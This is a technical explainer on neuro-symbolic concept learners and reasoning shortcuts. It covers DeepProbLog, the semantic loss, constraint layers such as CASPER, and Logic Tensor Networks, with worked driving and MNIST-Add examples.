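# Neuro-symbolic concept learning and the measurement of reasoning shortcuts

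## What is a neuro-symbolic concept learner, and what is a reasoning shortcut?

A neuro-symbolic concept learner is a machine-learning model that combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network extracts discrete facts from raw input, such as a photograph, and the rules turn those facts into an answer. Researchers developed this combination for settings such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where answers must respect known constraints and may later need to be explained. Developers usually train these models only on the final answers, so a model can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which the network extracts the wrong facts but the rules still turn them into correct answers.

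### The two stages

Most research on shortcuts concerns models called neuro-symbolic predictors. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a July 2026 overview by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, specifies the task of such a model by four things. The input is sensor data, typically the pixels of an image. A concept is a discrete, nameable property of that input, such as "red light" or "this digit is 4". A label is the final answer the model has to predict, such as "stop" or the sum of two digits. Background knowledge, which many papers call "prior knowledge", is a set of logical rules, written by someone in advance, that relate concepts to labels. The literature generally assumes these rules are correct.

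The rules relate concepts to labels and never refer to the input. Nobody can state a traffic rule in terms of pixel values, so the model has two stages. The first is the concept extractor, a neural network that maps the input to probabilities over concepts. On a dashcam image, it might give a probability of 0.9 to a red light, 0.2 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to a green light. The second is the inference layer, which uses the background knowledge to derive a label from those probabilities. If the rules require the car to stop at a red light, the inference layer will most likely output "stop". Some architectures apply the rules strictly and others approximate them, but a model that is certain of its concepts outputs the label that ordinary logic would give.

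A symbol's grounding is the link between the symbol in the rules and what it stands for in the input. In ordinary logic programming, the programmer establishes this link by using each symbol as its name suggests. A program that adds two digits, for example, might have ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the network determines when each symbol applies, and the symbol's name has no influence on training. Marconato and colleagues point out that the network may well use the first ten symbols for the right digit and the other ten for the left, since the sum is the same either way.

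### Two running examples

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task that became the field's standard exercise, now usually called MNIST-Add. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The input is a pair of these images, the concepts are the two digits, the label is their sum (a number from 0 to 18), and the background knowledge is the definition of addition. A training example might consist of an image of a 3, an image of a 5 and the number 8, with nothing to indicate which digit each image shows. A plain neural network can also learn to map pairs of images to the 19 possible sums, but it has to learn addition from examples, whereas the neuro-symbolic model is given addition and only has to learn to read the digits.

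The driving task is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam scenes. Its concepts are whether the scene contains a pedestrian, a red light, or a green light. The rule labels a scene "stop" if it contains a pedestrian or a red light, and "go" otherwise. Because the rule doesn't use green lights, an extractor could report them at random without losing label accuracy.

Both tasks leave the concepts unlabelled, but for different reasons. MNIST images come with digit labels, which experimenters withhold from the model and can then use to check the concepts it learns. In driving, labelling the concepts is expensive. The full BDD-OIA task, used in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), has four possible actions and 21 binary concepts, so an annotator who labels the concepts must make 21 judgements per frame instead of four.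 Researchers also hoped that these labels would be unnecessary. The same paper describes a general consensus in the field that the background knowledge alone would force the learned concepts to behave as intended.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

A tiny version of MNIST-Add, which Marconato and colleagues use in the 2026 overview, casts doubt on that hope. Suppose the training set has only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. Suppose also that the model has a per-object extractor, which looks at each image separately. The intended reading of the digits fits both labels. But the extractor could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The sums would then be 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, which match the labels even though all four digits are wrong. Many other readings fit equally well, since any two digits that sum to 9 can replace the first pair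 and any two that sum to 5 can replace the second.

This particular misreading is possible because there is too little data. One more example, a pair of 4s labeled 8, would rule it out, because reading both 4s as 3s would give a sum of 6.

The driving task is harder to repair. An extractor could systematically swap two of its concepts, so that "red light" fires for pedestrians and "pedestrian" fires for red lights. Because the rule joins the two with an "or", the swap does not change the result. In the numerical example above, the values 0.9 and 0.2 could change places and the car would still stop. An extractor could also merge the two concepts, with "red light" firing for either and "pedestrian" never firing, and every label would still be correct. Collecting more frames of the same kind does not help, because even if the training set had every possible combination of lights and pedestrians,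 the faulty models and the correct one would agree about the action on every frame.

The overview informally defines a reasoning shortcut as a situation in which a neuro-symbolic model predicts accurate labels that comply with the background knowledge by grounding its concepts incorrectly. This is possible only when the rules allow the correct label to follow from wrong concepts and the extractor is flexible enough to learn those concepts. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), label supervision alone does not logically distinguish the wrong concept assignment from the correct one, so standard gradient-based training has no mechanism for leaving a shortcut once it has found one.

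Reasoning shortcuts differ from the ordinary shortcuts of machine learning, in which a classifier relies on an accidental feature of the data, such as a watermark, the background of a photograph or the text printed on an X-ray scan. Both kinds are hard to detect from accuracy, and biased data can produce both. But an ordinary shortcut depends on which examples happened to enter the dataset, while a model can still confuse pedestrians with red lights when the dataset is complete and noiseless, because that confusion comes from the rule.

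A model will not necessarily take a shortcut that the rules permit, since it might still learn the intended concepts by luck or through some bias in its architecture. According to the 2026 overview, it is unknown how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems. In experiments, though, they occur under standard training conditions and across many benchmarks. On the full BDD-OIA task, the 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues found that a model trained without concept annotations predicted actions from poor concepts, in some cases assigning the same concepts to all the scenes that called for the same action.

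### What a shortcut leaves intact and what it damages

A model that has learned a shortcut still predicts labels accurately, at least on data that resemble the training set, and its labels still comply with the rules. Marconato and colleagues therefore hold that shortcuts are not a problem in applications where accurate and rule-abiding labels are the only goal. This seems right, but the inference layer ensures only that the label agrees with the rules *given the concepts the extractor outputs*. Whether the label agrees with the rules given what is actually on the road depends on how those concepts are grounded, and a change of rules can expose the difference.

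The standard example is an ambulance that reuses the concept extractor from the driving task. Developers add one rule, which lets the ambulance proceed through a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road. This works as intended if the concepts are correct. But both of the faulty extractors described above mistake a pedestrian on an otherwise clear road for a red light, so the new rule lets the ambulance drive on. The following table covers all four possible scenes and shows that the ordinary car behaves identically under all three extractors.

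| On the road | Ordinary car, any extractor | Ambulance in an emergency, correct concepts | Ambulance, concepts swapped | Ambulance, concepts merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | go | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | **go** | **go** |
| Red light only | stop | go | **stop** | go |
| Pedestrian and red light | stop | stop | stop | **go** |

The merged extractor is perhaps the more worrying of the two, because an engineer who tested the ambulance only at red lights without pedestrians would see no mistakes.

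A reasoning shortcut can make a model's explanations wrong even when the rules stay the same. One advantage of these models is that a user can inspect the concepts behind a decision. But when the car with the swapped concepts correctly stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that there is a red light, although the image contains none.

Reuse in later learning goes wrong in a similar way. Suppose the developers add a "stop sign" concept, with a rule that the car must stop at stop signs, and continue training. A network whose "red light" concept already covers other things may come to treat stop signs and red lights as the same. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied such sequences of tasks in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*. In one of their benchmarks, the model decides whether two objects match. In a simplified version that involves only colour, the first task shows only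 grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. The model can learn grey and red properly in the first task, then merge all four colours into two concepts in the second. Its answers stay correct on both tasks because neither compares an old colour with a new one. It will give the wrong answer when a later task compares two of the merged colours.

Reasoning shortcuts can also undermine formal verification. An engineer may want to prove that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road, but the proof relies on the extractor's definition of "pedestrian". If that definition actually picks out red lights, the proof can be valid and still establish nothing about pedestrians. In all these cases, as *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) observes, the error surfaces only in downstream tasks that reuse the concepts.

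### From symbol grounding to reasoning shortcuts

Before these models existed, Harnad (1990) raised the question that underlies them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself, as opposed to the people who interpret it. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each unknown symbol leads only to more unknown symbols. He proposed a hybrid system in which neural networks would learn to recognise elementary categories from sensory input, and symbols would combine those categories. Someone who could recognise horses and stripes, and who knew that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could then identify a zebra at first sight.

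This is close to the two-stage design, but the feedback differs in an important way. Harnad's network was to learn from examples "paired with feedback indicating their names", so it would see a horse and receive the word "horse". A neuro-symbolic predictor normally receives only the label, which is like teaching it "horse" and "stripes" by saying whether each animal is a zebra. Because a zebra must meet both conditions and their order doesn't matter, a learner could swap the two words and still identify every zebra. Harnad also remarked in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that an AI system that performs well with symbols alone doesn't need intrinsic meaning. The present-day view that shortcuts are harmless where only the labels matter is somewhat similar.

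When Manhaeve and colleagues presented DeepProbLog in 2018, they noted that their digit classifier was not trained separately and that its output was a latent representation, which the training data never specify directly. They also expected that developers could reuse the learned network for arbitrary tasks involving digits, which depends on the network having learned the actual digits. The 2026 overview lists this paper among the early works in which researchers observed shortcuts, along with Chang and colleagues (2020) and Topan and colleagues (2021). For some years the remedies were heuristic, and nobody had a general account of the cause.

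Marconato and colleagues introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" in their 2023 paper on continual learning. They proved that a DeepProbLog-type model fits its training data as well as possible exactly when, for every example, it gives probability only to combinations of concepts for which the rules allow the correct label. The true concepts meet this condition, but other combinations may meet it too.

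Later that year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* formally defined a shortcut as a distribution over concepts that achieves the maximum likelihood on the training set but differs from the true distribution. Because a shortcut must achieve maximum likelihood, the definition excludes the ordinary mistakes of a half-trained network, which better optimisation or more examples can in principle correct. The definition also allowed Marconato and colleagues to count the shortcuts that a given task admits.

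*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for concepts as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which each rule and label restricts the possible readings, and tests whether exactly one reading remains. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in those constraints, which arise, for example, when the constraints fall into groups that share no concepts. This happens in the tiny MNIST-Add training set, where no example pairs a 4 or a 5 with a 2 or a 3, so the extractor can misread one pair of digits without affecting the other. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (October 2026) still starts from the observation that shortcuts cannot be seen in the labels.

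## How do probabilistic-logic models learn concepts?

Probabilistic-logic models learn concepts indirectly, by adjusting the concept extractor until the rules give the correct labels a high probability. DeepProbLog is the best-known model of this kind, and most of its successors either compute the same label probability more efficiently or approximate it.

### From concept probabilities to a label probability

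DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, an older programming language in which each basic fact has some probability of being true. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) illustrate ProbLog in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* with a burglar alarm. A burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. If the alarm goes off, a neighbour, Mary, hears it with probability 0.5, and calls if she does. Each assignment of true or false to the basic facts is a "possible world". The probability that Mary calls is the total probability of all the worlds in which the rules imply her call, here 0.14.

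DeepProbLog's one addition is that a neural network can supply the probabilities. The program for MNIST-Add needs only two lines. One declares a network that maps an image to a probability for each of the ten digits, and the other defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits. Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, so the label is 1. Only two readings give that label, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. In Manhaeve and colleagues' example, the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 and 0.6. The probability of the correct label is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

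The general formula follows the same pattern. Let x be the input, c a complete combination of concepts, y a label and K the background knowledge. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c for which c and y together satisfy K.

The extractor outputs a separate probability for each concept, and DeepProbLog multiplies them to get the probability of a combination:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x).

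This multiplication relies on the independence assumption, that the concepts are statistically independent given the input, which limits how a model can represent joint uncertainty about them. If the rules allow several labels for the same combination of concepts, the formula also needs a normalising factor, and DeepProbLog divides the probability equally among those labels. In MNIST-Add and the driving task, each combination of concepts has exactly one label, so the factor is 1.

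Training minimises the loss −ln p(y | x), averaged over the training set. In the example above, the loss is −ln 0.50, or about 0.69.

### Training on an ambiguous label

For the dashcam image from the first section, the extractor gives a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. In this example, the correct label is "stop". The two concepts can combine in four ways.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label under the rule |
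|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three "stop" rows add up to 0.92. Subtracting the probability that both hazards are absent from 1 is quicker and gives the same result, 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The loss on this image is −ln 0.92, or about 0.083.

If the extractor swaps the two concepts, as in the first section, the probability of "stop" is still 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. The loss is still 0.083, so it does not favor the correct version over the swapped one.

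The gradient also influences which of several equally good solutions training reaches. If r is the probability of a red light and q is the probability of a pedestrian, then p(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q). The derivative of p(stop) is 1 − q = 0.8 with respect to r and 1 − r = 0.1 with respect to q, so a small increase in r raises p(stop) eight times as much as the same increase in q. This is because a pedestrian changes the label only when there is no red light, and the extractor gives that a probability of 0.1. The burglar alarm example has the same "or", and Manhaeve and colleagues calculate a derivative of 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.40 for the burglary, so the more likely cause again has the larger derivative.

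A network adjusts its probabilities indirectly, by changing internal scores that a sigmoid function typically converts into probabilities. Because the sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1, the conversion weakens the push on the red light but doesn't reverse it. The two derivatives with respect to the scores are in the ratio r to q, which here is 4.5 to 1. Training on a "stop" image therefore mostly strengthens the concept that is already more probable.

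If the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, such a step improves the label prediction but makes the concept predictions worse. As r approaches 1, the derivative for the pedestrian approaches zero, so the image provides less and less training signal about pedestrians. Only one combination of concepts fits a "go" image, so these images push both probabilities down. But they can't help separate the two hazards, because neither appears in them. An extractor that starts with higher values for "red light" can therefore end up predicting a red light for every hazard and a pedestrian for none, which is the merged extractor described earlier.

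Training on MNIST-Add also tends to favour the leading interpretation. In the example with the label 1, the derivative is 0.6 for reading the first image as a 0 and 0.2 for reading it as a 1. But other training examples can correct a wrong lead, because a sum of 0 requires two 0s and a sum of 18 requires two 9s. According to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), the full task, with all possible digit pairs, is provably free of deterministic shortcuts, which are wrong groundings that always map each combination of true concepts to the same combination of learned concepts. In *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a network trained with only the sums as labels learned to read digits with about 97% accuracy.

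MNIST-Add is therefore a good test of whether a model can handle a large sum, but success on it is little evidence that the model would avoid shortcuts on other tasks. Most of the scaling results below have the same limitation because they use longer versions of MNIST-Add.

### Why the sum is expensive, and how a circuit shortens it

With k yes-or-no concepts, there are 2ᵏ combinations. The simplified driving rule has four that matter, but the 21 concepts of the full BDD-OIA task have more than two million, and the model must compute the sum for every training image. Two numbers of N digits each have 10²ᴺ possible readings, so a pair of four-digit numbers has 100 million. Adding up the weights of all the combinations that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting, and no known method is efficient in the worst case.

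DeepProbLog avoids listing the combinations through knowledge compilation, which converts the rules into a compact arithmetic formula. Manhaeve and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Grounding keeps only the facts and rules that can affect the label in question. For a sum of 1, it drops every digit above 1.
2. The program rewrites what remains as a single logical formula over the concepts.
3. It compiles that formula into a decision diagram, a structure in which alternatives never overlap.
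4. It replaces each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication. The result is an arithmetic circuit, which takes the network's probabilities as inputs and outputs the probability of the label.

The driving rule shows why the third step is necessary. Its formula for "stop" is "red light or pedestrian". Replacing the "or" with a plus sign before compilation would count scenes with both hazards twice and give 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is not a possible probability. Compilation turns the formula into something like "red light, or no red light and a pedestrian". These alternatives exclude each other, so the circuit can add them: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The circuit saves little work with two concepts, but if a rule joined 21 hazards with "or", the full sum would have over two million terms, while a circuit that takes the hazards one at a time would need only 21.

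The same circuit also computes the derivatives needed for training. Each node stores a probability and its derivatives, and the sum and product rules combine them from the leaves to the root. The chain rule then gives the derivatives with respect to the network's weights, so the whole model can be trained with one procedure.

Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, as Marconato and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on continual learning, and some rules have no compact circuit. DeepProbLog must record every way to derive a label before it can calculate anything, and Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *DPNL* that this step can itself become the bottleneck. When they trained DeepProbLog to add two-digit numbers, the reasoning took about 0.48 seconds per example, but with three-digit numbers it exceeded their time limit.

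### Faster ways to calculate the sum

NeurASP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, differs from DeepProbLog mainly in its rule language. It connects a neural network to answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. This is convenient for puzzles and other problems with many constraints. But NeurASP still computes the exact sum, so in the worst case it needs as much computation as DeepProbLog.

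Scallop (Huang and colleagues, 2021) shortens the sum by keeping only the k most probable proofs of a label, where a proof is a set of facts sufficient to derive it. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) observes that the discarded proofs contribute neither probability nor gradient. This could matter for shortcuts. In the driving task, "stop" has two proofs, one from the red light and one from the pedestrian. With k = 1, only the red-light proof remains, so the probability of "stop" becomes 0.9 and its derivative with respect to the pedestrian's probability falls from 0.1 to zero. Setting k = 2 would restore the exact result here, but larger tasks can have far more proofs than any practical k.

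In *A-NeSI* (2022), van Krieken and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with neural networks. One network learns to predict the label probability from the concept probabilities, and another learns to predict which concepts best explain a given label. Once trained, the networks are fast no matter how many combinations the exact sum contains. According to *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a significant limitation is that the method needs a prior over beliefs, which is an assumption about which concept probabilities the extractor is likely to output. A-NeSI also gives no bound on its approximation error.

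Valentin and colleagues do provide such a bound. DPNL assigns the concepts one at a time and checks after each one whether the label is certain, impossible or still open. In the driving example, once the red light is assigned as present, the label must be "stop", so the search adds 0.9 to the total and skips the pedestrian in that branch. The probability of "stop" must then lie between 0.9 and 1. The exact version continues until it reaches 0.92, while an approximate version could stop early and return the midpoint, 0.95, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.05.

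On four-digit numbers, exact DPNL reached 83.2% accuracy with 6.1 seconds of reasoning per example, while a version with a time limit reached 82.7% in 0.27 seconds. At eight digits, the exact version timed out. The time-limited version averaged 72.3%, with a standard deviation of almost 26 points across runs, while A-NeSI reached 70.2% and was more than a hundred times as fast. DPNL also handled the task of deciding whether a full Sudoku grid of handwritten digits is valid, where each grid has 10⁸¹ possible readings. It scored 75.7%, against 72.3% for A-NeSI. However, both models started the Sudoku experiment with a pretrained digit classifier, so the result concerns reasoning speed more than concept learning.

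*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest with long numbers. It assigns probabilities to the steps of a proof instead of to possible worlds. At each step a neural network gives a probability to every possible next move, and the probability of a label is the total probability of all sequences of moves that prove it. Many sequences share intermediate goals, so the program can use dynamic programming, calculating the value of each goal once and reusing it. Column addition suggests why this can work so well. After each column, only the carry affects the rest of the sum, so the work can grow with the number of columns instead of the number of possible readings.

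The table gives the test accuracies that Jiao and colleagues report for sums of two N-digit numbers, with training limited to 24 hours. DeepStochLog and DeepSoftLog are earlier exact systems from the same family. The last row shows how often a classifier that reads single digits with 99.07% accuracy would get every digit right.

| System | N = 4 | N = 15 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
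| DeepStochLog | 92.7% | timed out | – | – |
| DeepSoftLog | 93.5% | 77.1% | timed out | – |
| Scallop | 92.3% | timed out | – | – |
| A-NeSI | 92.6% | 75.9% | timed out | – |
| DeepProofLog, dynamic programming | 94.0% | 80.8% | 37.8% | 6.0% |
| Classifier with 99.07% accuracy per digit | 92.9% | 75.8% | 15.4% | 0.009% |

The low figures on the right can result from a few misread digits even when the reasoning is sound. A pair of 100-digit numbers contains 200 images, and one misread digit normally makes the sum wrong. If errors are independent, an accuracy of 37.8% corresponds to reading about 99.5% of the digits correctly, which is impressive for a network trained with only the sums as labels. A version of DeepProofLog that samples proofs instead of using dynamic programming did nearly as well at 15 digits, with 76.9%, but scored zero at 100.

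Time-outs and accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. DeepSoftLog timed out at 100 digits in this table, but Konathala and colleagues report that it finished and reached 28% when they trained it with full supervision and a limit of five seconds per training example. A-NeSI scores 92.6% here on four-digit numbers but at most 66% in the experiments of Valentin and colleagues, who gave it a much shorter training budget. On a leaf-classification task with only 120 combinations of concepts, they also found that exact DPNL identified the species in 81% of cases and DeepProbLog in 43%. Both methods calculate the same sum exactly, so the difference probably comes from the implementations or the training settings rather than the logic.

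Other recent systems keep the calculation but make better use of graphics processors. KLay reorganises arithmetic circuits so that a processor can evaluate many parts at once, and Lobster compiles entire logic programs for the same hardware. KLay still timed out at four digits in the comparison by Jiao and colleagues. A better formula can help more. *NeSyCat Torch* computes the distribution of a sum of two independent digits as a convolution, which graphics processors perform quickly. It scored 94.2% on single-digit addition, compared with 92.2% for DeepProbLog with the same network, batch size and number of training passes.

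### The semantic loss

All the models so far apply the rules whenever they make a prediction. The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies them only during training. In the version that researchers use to study shortcuts, a neural network outputs both the concepts and the label, and training minimises

label loss + μ × semantic loss,

where the label loss is the usual penalty for a wrong answer and μ is a weight that the developer chooses. The semantic loss is −ln Σ p(c | x), summed over every combination of concepts that fits the correct label. This is the same sum as in DeepProbLog, and developers use the same compilation techniques to calculate it. For the driving image it equals −ln 0.92, about 0.083.

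Since the sum is the same, the semantic loss permits the same shortcuts. Swapping the red light and the pedestrian leaves the penalty at 0.083, and the derivatives favour the leading concept as before. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that DeepProbLog's reasoning layer and the semantic loss have the same effect on the network. The two methods differ somewhat in which rules a developer can write. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that the semantic loss works only with propositional logic, whose formulas refer to a fixed list of facts. DeepProbLog also accepts rules with variables, such as a definition of addition that covers any two images.

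The more important difference is that at test time the network outputs a label directly, without using the rules. This makes prediction fast, and the developer can discard the circuit after training, which saves memory. But the label may contradict the concepts. Suppose that for a new image the network gives 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and separately gives 0.6 to "go" and 0.4 to "stop". The car would go, even though the red light the network predicted means it should stop. Marconato and colleagues explain in the 2026 overview that only a semantic loss of exactly zero would rule out such contradictions on the training data, and even then they might occur on new images.

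Keeping the logic in the model also seems to improve accuracy. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) presents a common framework for running such models. It reports its best accuracy on MNIST addition when the logic is built into the architecture, between about 92% and 98% depending on the number of digits.

### Layers that guarantee valid outputs

In DeepProbLog, a label that contradicts every possible combination of concepts has a probability of exactly zero, so the model never predicts it. Semantic probabilistic layers, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues introduced in 2022, extend this kind of guarantee to networks that predict many connected outputs at once, such as the squares of a route on a map. The layer multiplies the network's distribution over complete outputs by a circuit that equals 1 for outputs that satisfy the rules and 0 for the rest, then rescales the results so they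 sum to 1.

If we treat the concepts and the action in the conflicting prediction above as independent, the network gives a probability of 0.92 × 0.6 = 0.552 to outputs in which the car drives on despite a hazard, and 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032 to outputs in which it stops for no reason. The layer removes both, leaving 0.368 for stopping at a hazard and 0.048 for driving on a clear road. Rescaling turns these into about 0.88 and 0.12. The action therefore changes from "go" to "stop", whereas the semantic loss would leave the contradiction in place.

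As with any inference layer, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the concepts are grounded correctly. If an image showed only a pedestrian, the layer would leave the output "red light, no pedestrian, stop" unchanged.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because the layer must rescale the distribution for every input. Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where the task was to find the route with the lowest total weight from one corner to the other. A route is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal. Both semantic probabilistic layers and DeepProbLog exceeded the time limit even on the smaller maps of 12 by 12 squares. On maps of 30 by 30, an ordinary neural network produced valid routes 6.4% of the time, and the approximate methods that finished did no better.

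Their own layer, CASPER, produced valid routes every time at both sizes. It processes the outputs one at a time, in an order the developer chooses, and at each step allows only values that fit the choices already made. If the network gives the highest probability to a forbidden value, CASPER changes the probabilities just enough for an allowed value to become the most probable. In the driving example, if the concepts came first, "stop" would rise to slightly above 0.5 and "go" would fall to slightly below it. If the action came first, "go" would remain and CASPER would change the red light to "absent", so the order can determine which part of a contradictory prediction is kept. The guarantee applies only to the most probable value of each output, whereas a semantic probabilistic layer gives every invalid combination zero probability.

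A valid route isn't always optimal, and on the larger maps only 12.1% of CASPER's routes were. On the smaller maps, 78.7% were optimal, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary network. The share fell to 57.8% when Konathala and colleagues trained with CASPER but removed it for testing, and was 78.3% when they added it only for testing. Nearly all the benefit on this task therefore came from applying the rules at prediction time, the step that the semantic loss omits. CASPER also scaled to sums of 1,024 handwritten digits, but the network in those experiments was trained under full supervision, so they don't show that it can learn the digits from sums alone.

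## How do fuzzy-logic and abductive models differ?

Fuzzy-logic models turn the rules into arithmetic on degrees of truth, then train the concept extractor to make the rules as true as possible. Abductive models leave the rules unchanged and work backwards from the correct label to find a combination of concepts that would explain it. The extractor then learns to predict those concepts. Logic Tensor Networks are the best-known fuzzy-logic method, and abductive learning is the best-known abductive one. Neither method has to calculate the label probability that DeepProbLog maximises.

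### Logic Tensor Networks

In fuzzy logic, a statement can have any truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) used this idea to define learning as a search for the network that comes closest to satisfying a set of formulas. The standard version of the method comes from a 2020 paper of the same name by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues.

A neural network gives each concept a truth value, and differentiable operators replace the logical connectives, so every rule has a truth value too. By default these operators come from product logic, where "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is ab, "a or b" is a + b − ab, and "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab. For the dashcam image with values of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, "red light or pedestrian" has a truth value of 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. Training minimises 1 minus the truth value of the rules, averaged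 over the training set, so the loss on this image is 0.08 if the label is "stop".

Rules that contain "for all" or "there exists" need an operator that combines many truth values. Badreddine and colleagues use generalised means with an adjustable exponent p:

for all: 1 − (mean of (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

there exists: (mean of aᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1, "for all" and "there exists" are both the ordinary average. As p grows, "for all" approaches the smallest value and "there exists" approaches the largest. For the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, "for all" gives 0.70 at p = 1 and 0.59 at p = 2.

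In MNIST-Add, the rule is that for every training example there are two digits that match the two images and add up to the label. The earlier example with the label 1 had two possible readings, with values of 0.48 and 0.02. DeepProbLog adds these values to get 0.50, while a Logic Tensor Network with p = 1 averages them to get 0.25, so a change that raises one model's result also raises the other's. With a higher p, each reading gets training signal in proportion to its value raised to the power p − 1, so the stronger reading gets 24 times as much as the weaker one at p = 2 and almost eight million times as much at p = 6.

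This is a problem early in training, when the network's preferences are random. In experiments with two-digit numbers, Badreddine and colleagues got poor results when they used p = 2 from the start. Gradually increasing p from 1 to 6 worked best. The network also learned adequately with p kept at 1, but the operator is then an average, which is a poor translation of "there exists".

About one run in five still got stuck in a local optimum at the start, so Badreddine and colleagues averaged the best 10 of 15 runs for each method they ran. They found accuracy similar to the published figures for DeepProbLog. Because the average excludes the failed runs, it shows how well the method can learn but not how reliably.

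Later versions mostly extend the language. *LTNtorch* (2024), a software library, lets developers choose between three fuzzy logics. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the method to records such as loan applications and adds a procedure for pruning rules. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) adds variables for positions in a structure, such as time steps in a video or nodes in a graph, so users can write rules such as "whatever holds at one time step also holds at the next."

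The running example is a video in which a handwritten digit gradually appears. The label gives only the digit, and the network must also learn a concept called "complete" for individual frames. The rules require the first frame to be incomplete and the last to be complete, and they don't allow a complete digit to become incomplete again. Complete frames must show the labelled digit, and incomplete frames must count as "unknown". These rules seem to allow a shortcut, because a network that classifies a digit as complete when it is half drawn but already recognisable would satisfy all of them.

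### One rule under three fuzzy logics

The choice of operators affects what the network learns. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compared many of them, including the three most common sets. The table applies these three sets to the dashcam image. The last two columns show how fast the truth value of "red light or pedestrian" rises with each concept.

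| Fuzzy logic | a and b | a or b | Red light (0.9) or pedestrian (0.2) | Derivative, red light | Derivative, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gödel | smaller of a and b | larger of a and b | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a + b, but at most 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Product logic gives the same value and derivatives as DeepProbLog. Gödel logic sends the whole training signal to the concept the network already scores highest, so if the network scores "red light" above "pedestrian" on an image of a pedestrian, it learns nothing about pedestrians from that image. Łukasiewicz logic evaluates the rule as fully true and gives no training signal.

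Łukasiewicz logic can also be satisfied by concepts to which the network gives values below 0.5. Suppose the rule included a third hazard, cyclists, and the network gave all three hazards a value of 0.4. Their sum is above 1, so the rule for "stop" would be fully true and training would end. But a model that then rounded these values would treat all three hazards as absent and predict "go". More generally, Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that for some problems, the values that maximise a fuzzy formula don't correspond to any true-or-false solution of the original rule.

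Product logic matches probability in the table only because each concept occurs once in the rule. If A has a probability of 0.9, "A and A" also has a probability of 0.9, because it states the same fact twice. Product logic multiplies the two occurrences as if they were independent and gets 0.81. Gödel logic gives 0.9 and Łukasiewicz logic 0.8. The repetition also changes the gradient in product logic from 1 to 1.8, because the derivative of a² is 2a.

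Even a statement with no information can influence training. "A or not A" is true whatever the image shows, but if A has the value a = 0.9, the statement's value in product logic is 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Its derivative with respect to a is 2a − 1 = 0.8, so training would push A towards 1. If A had started below 0.5, the derivative would be negative and training would push it towards 0.

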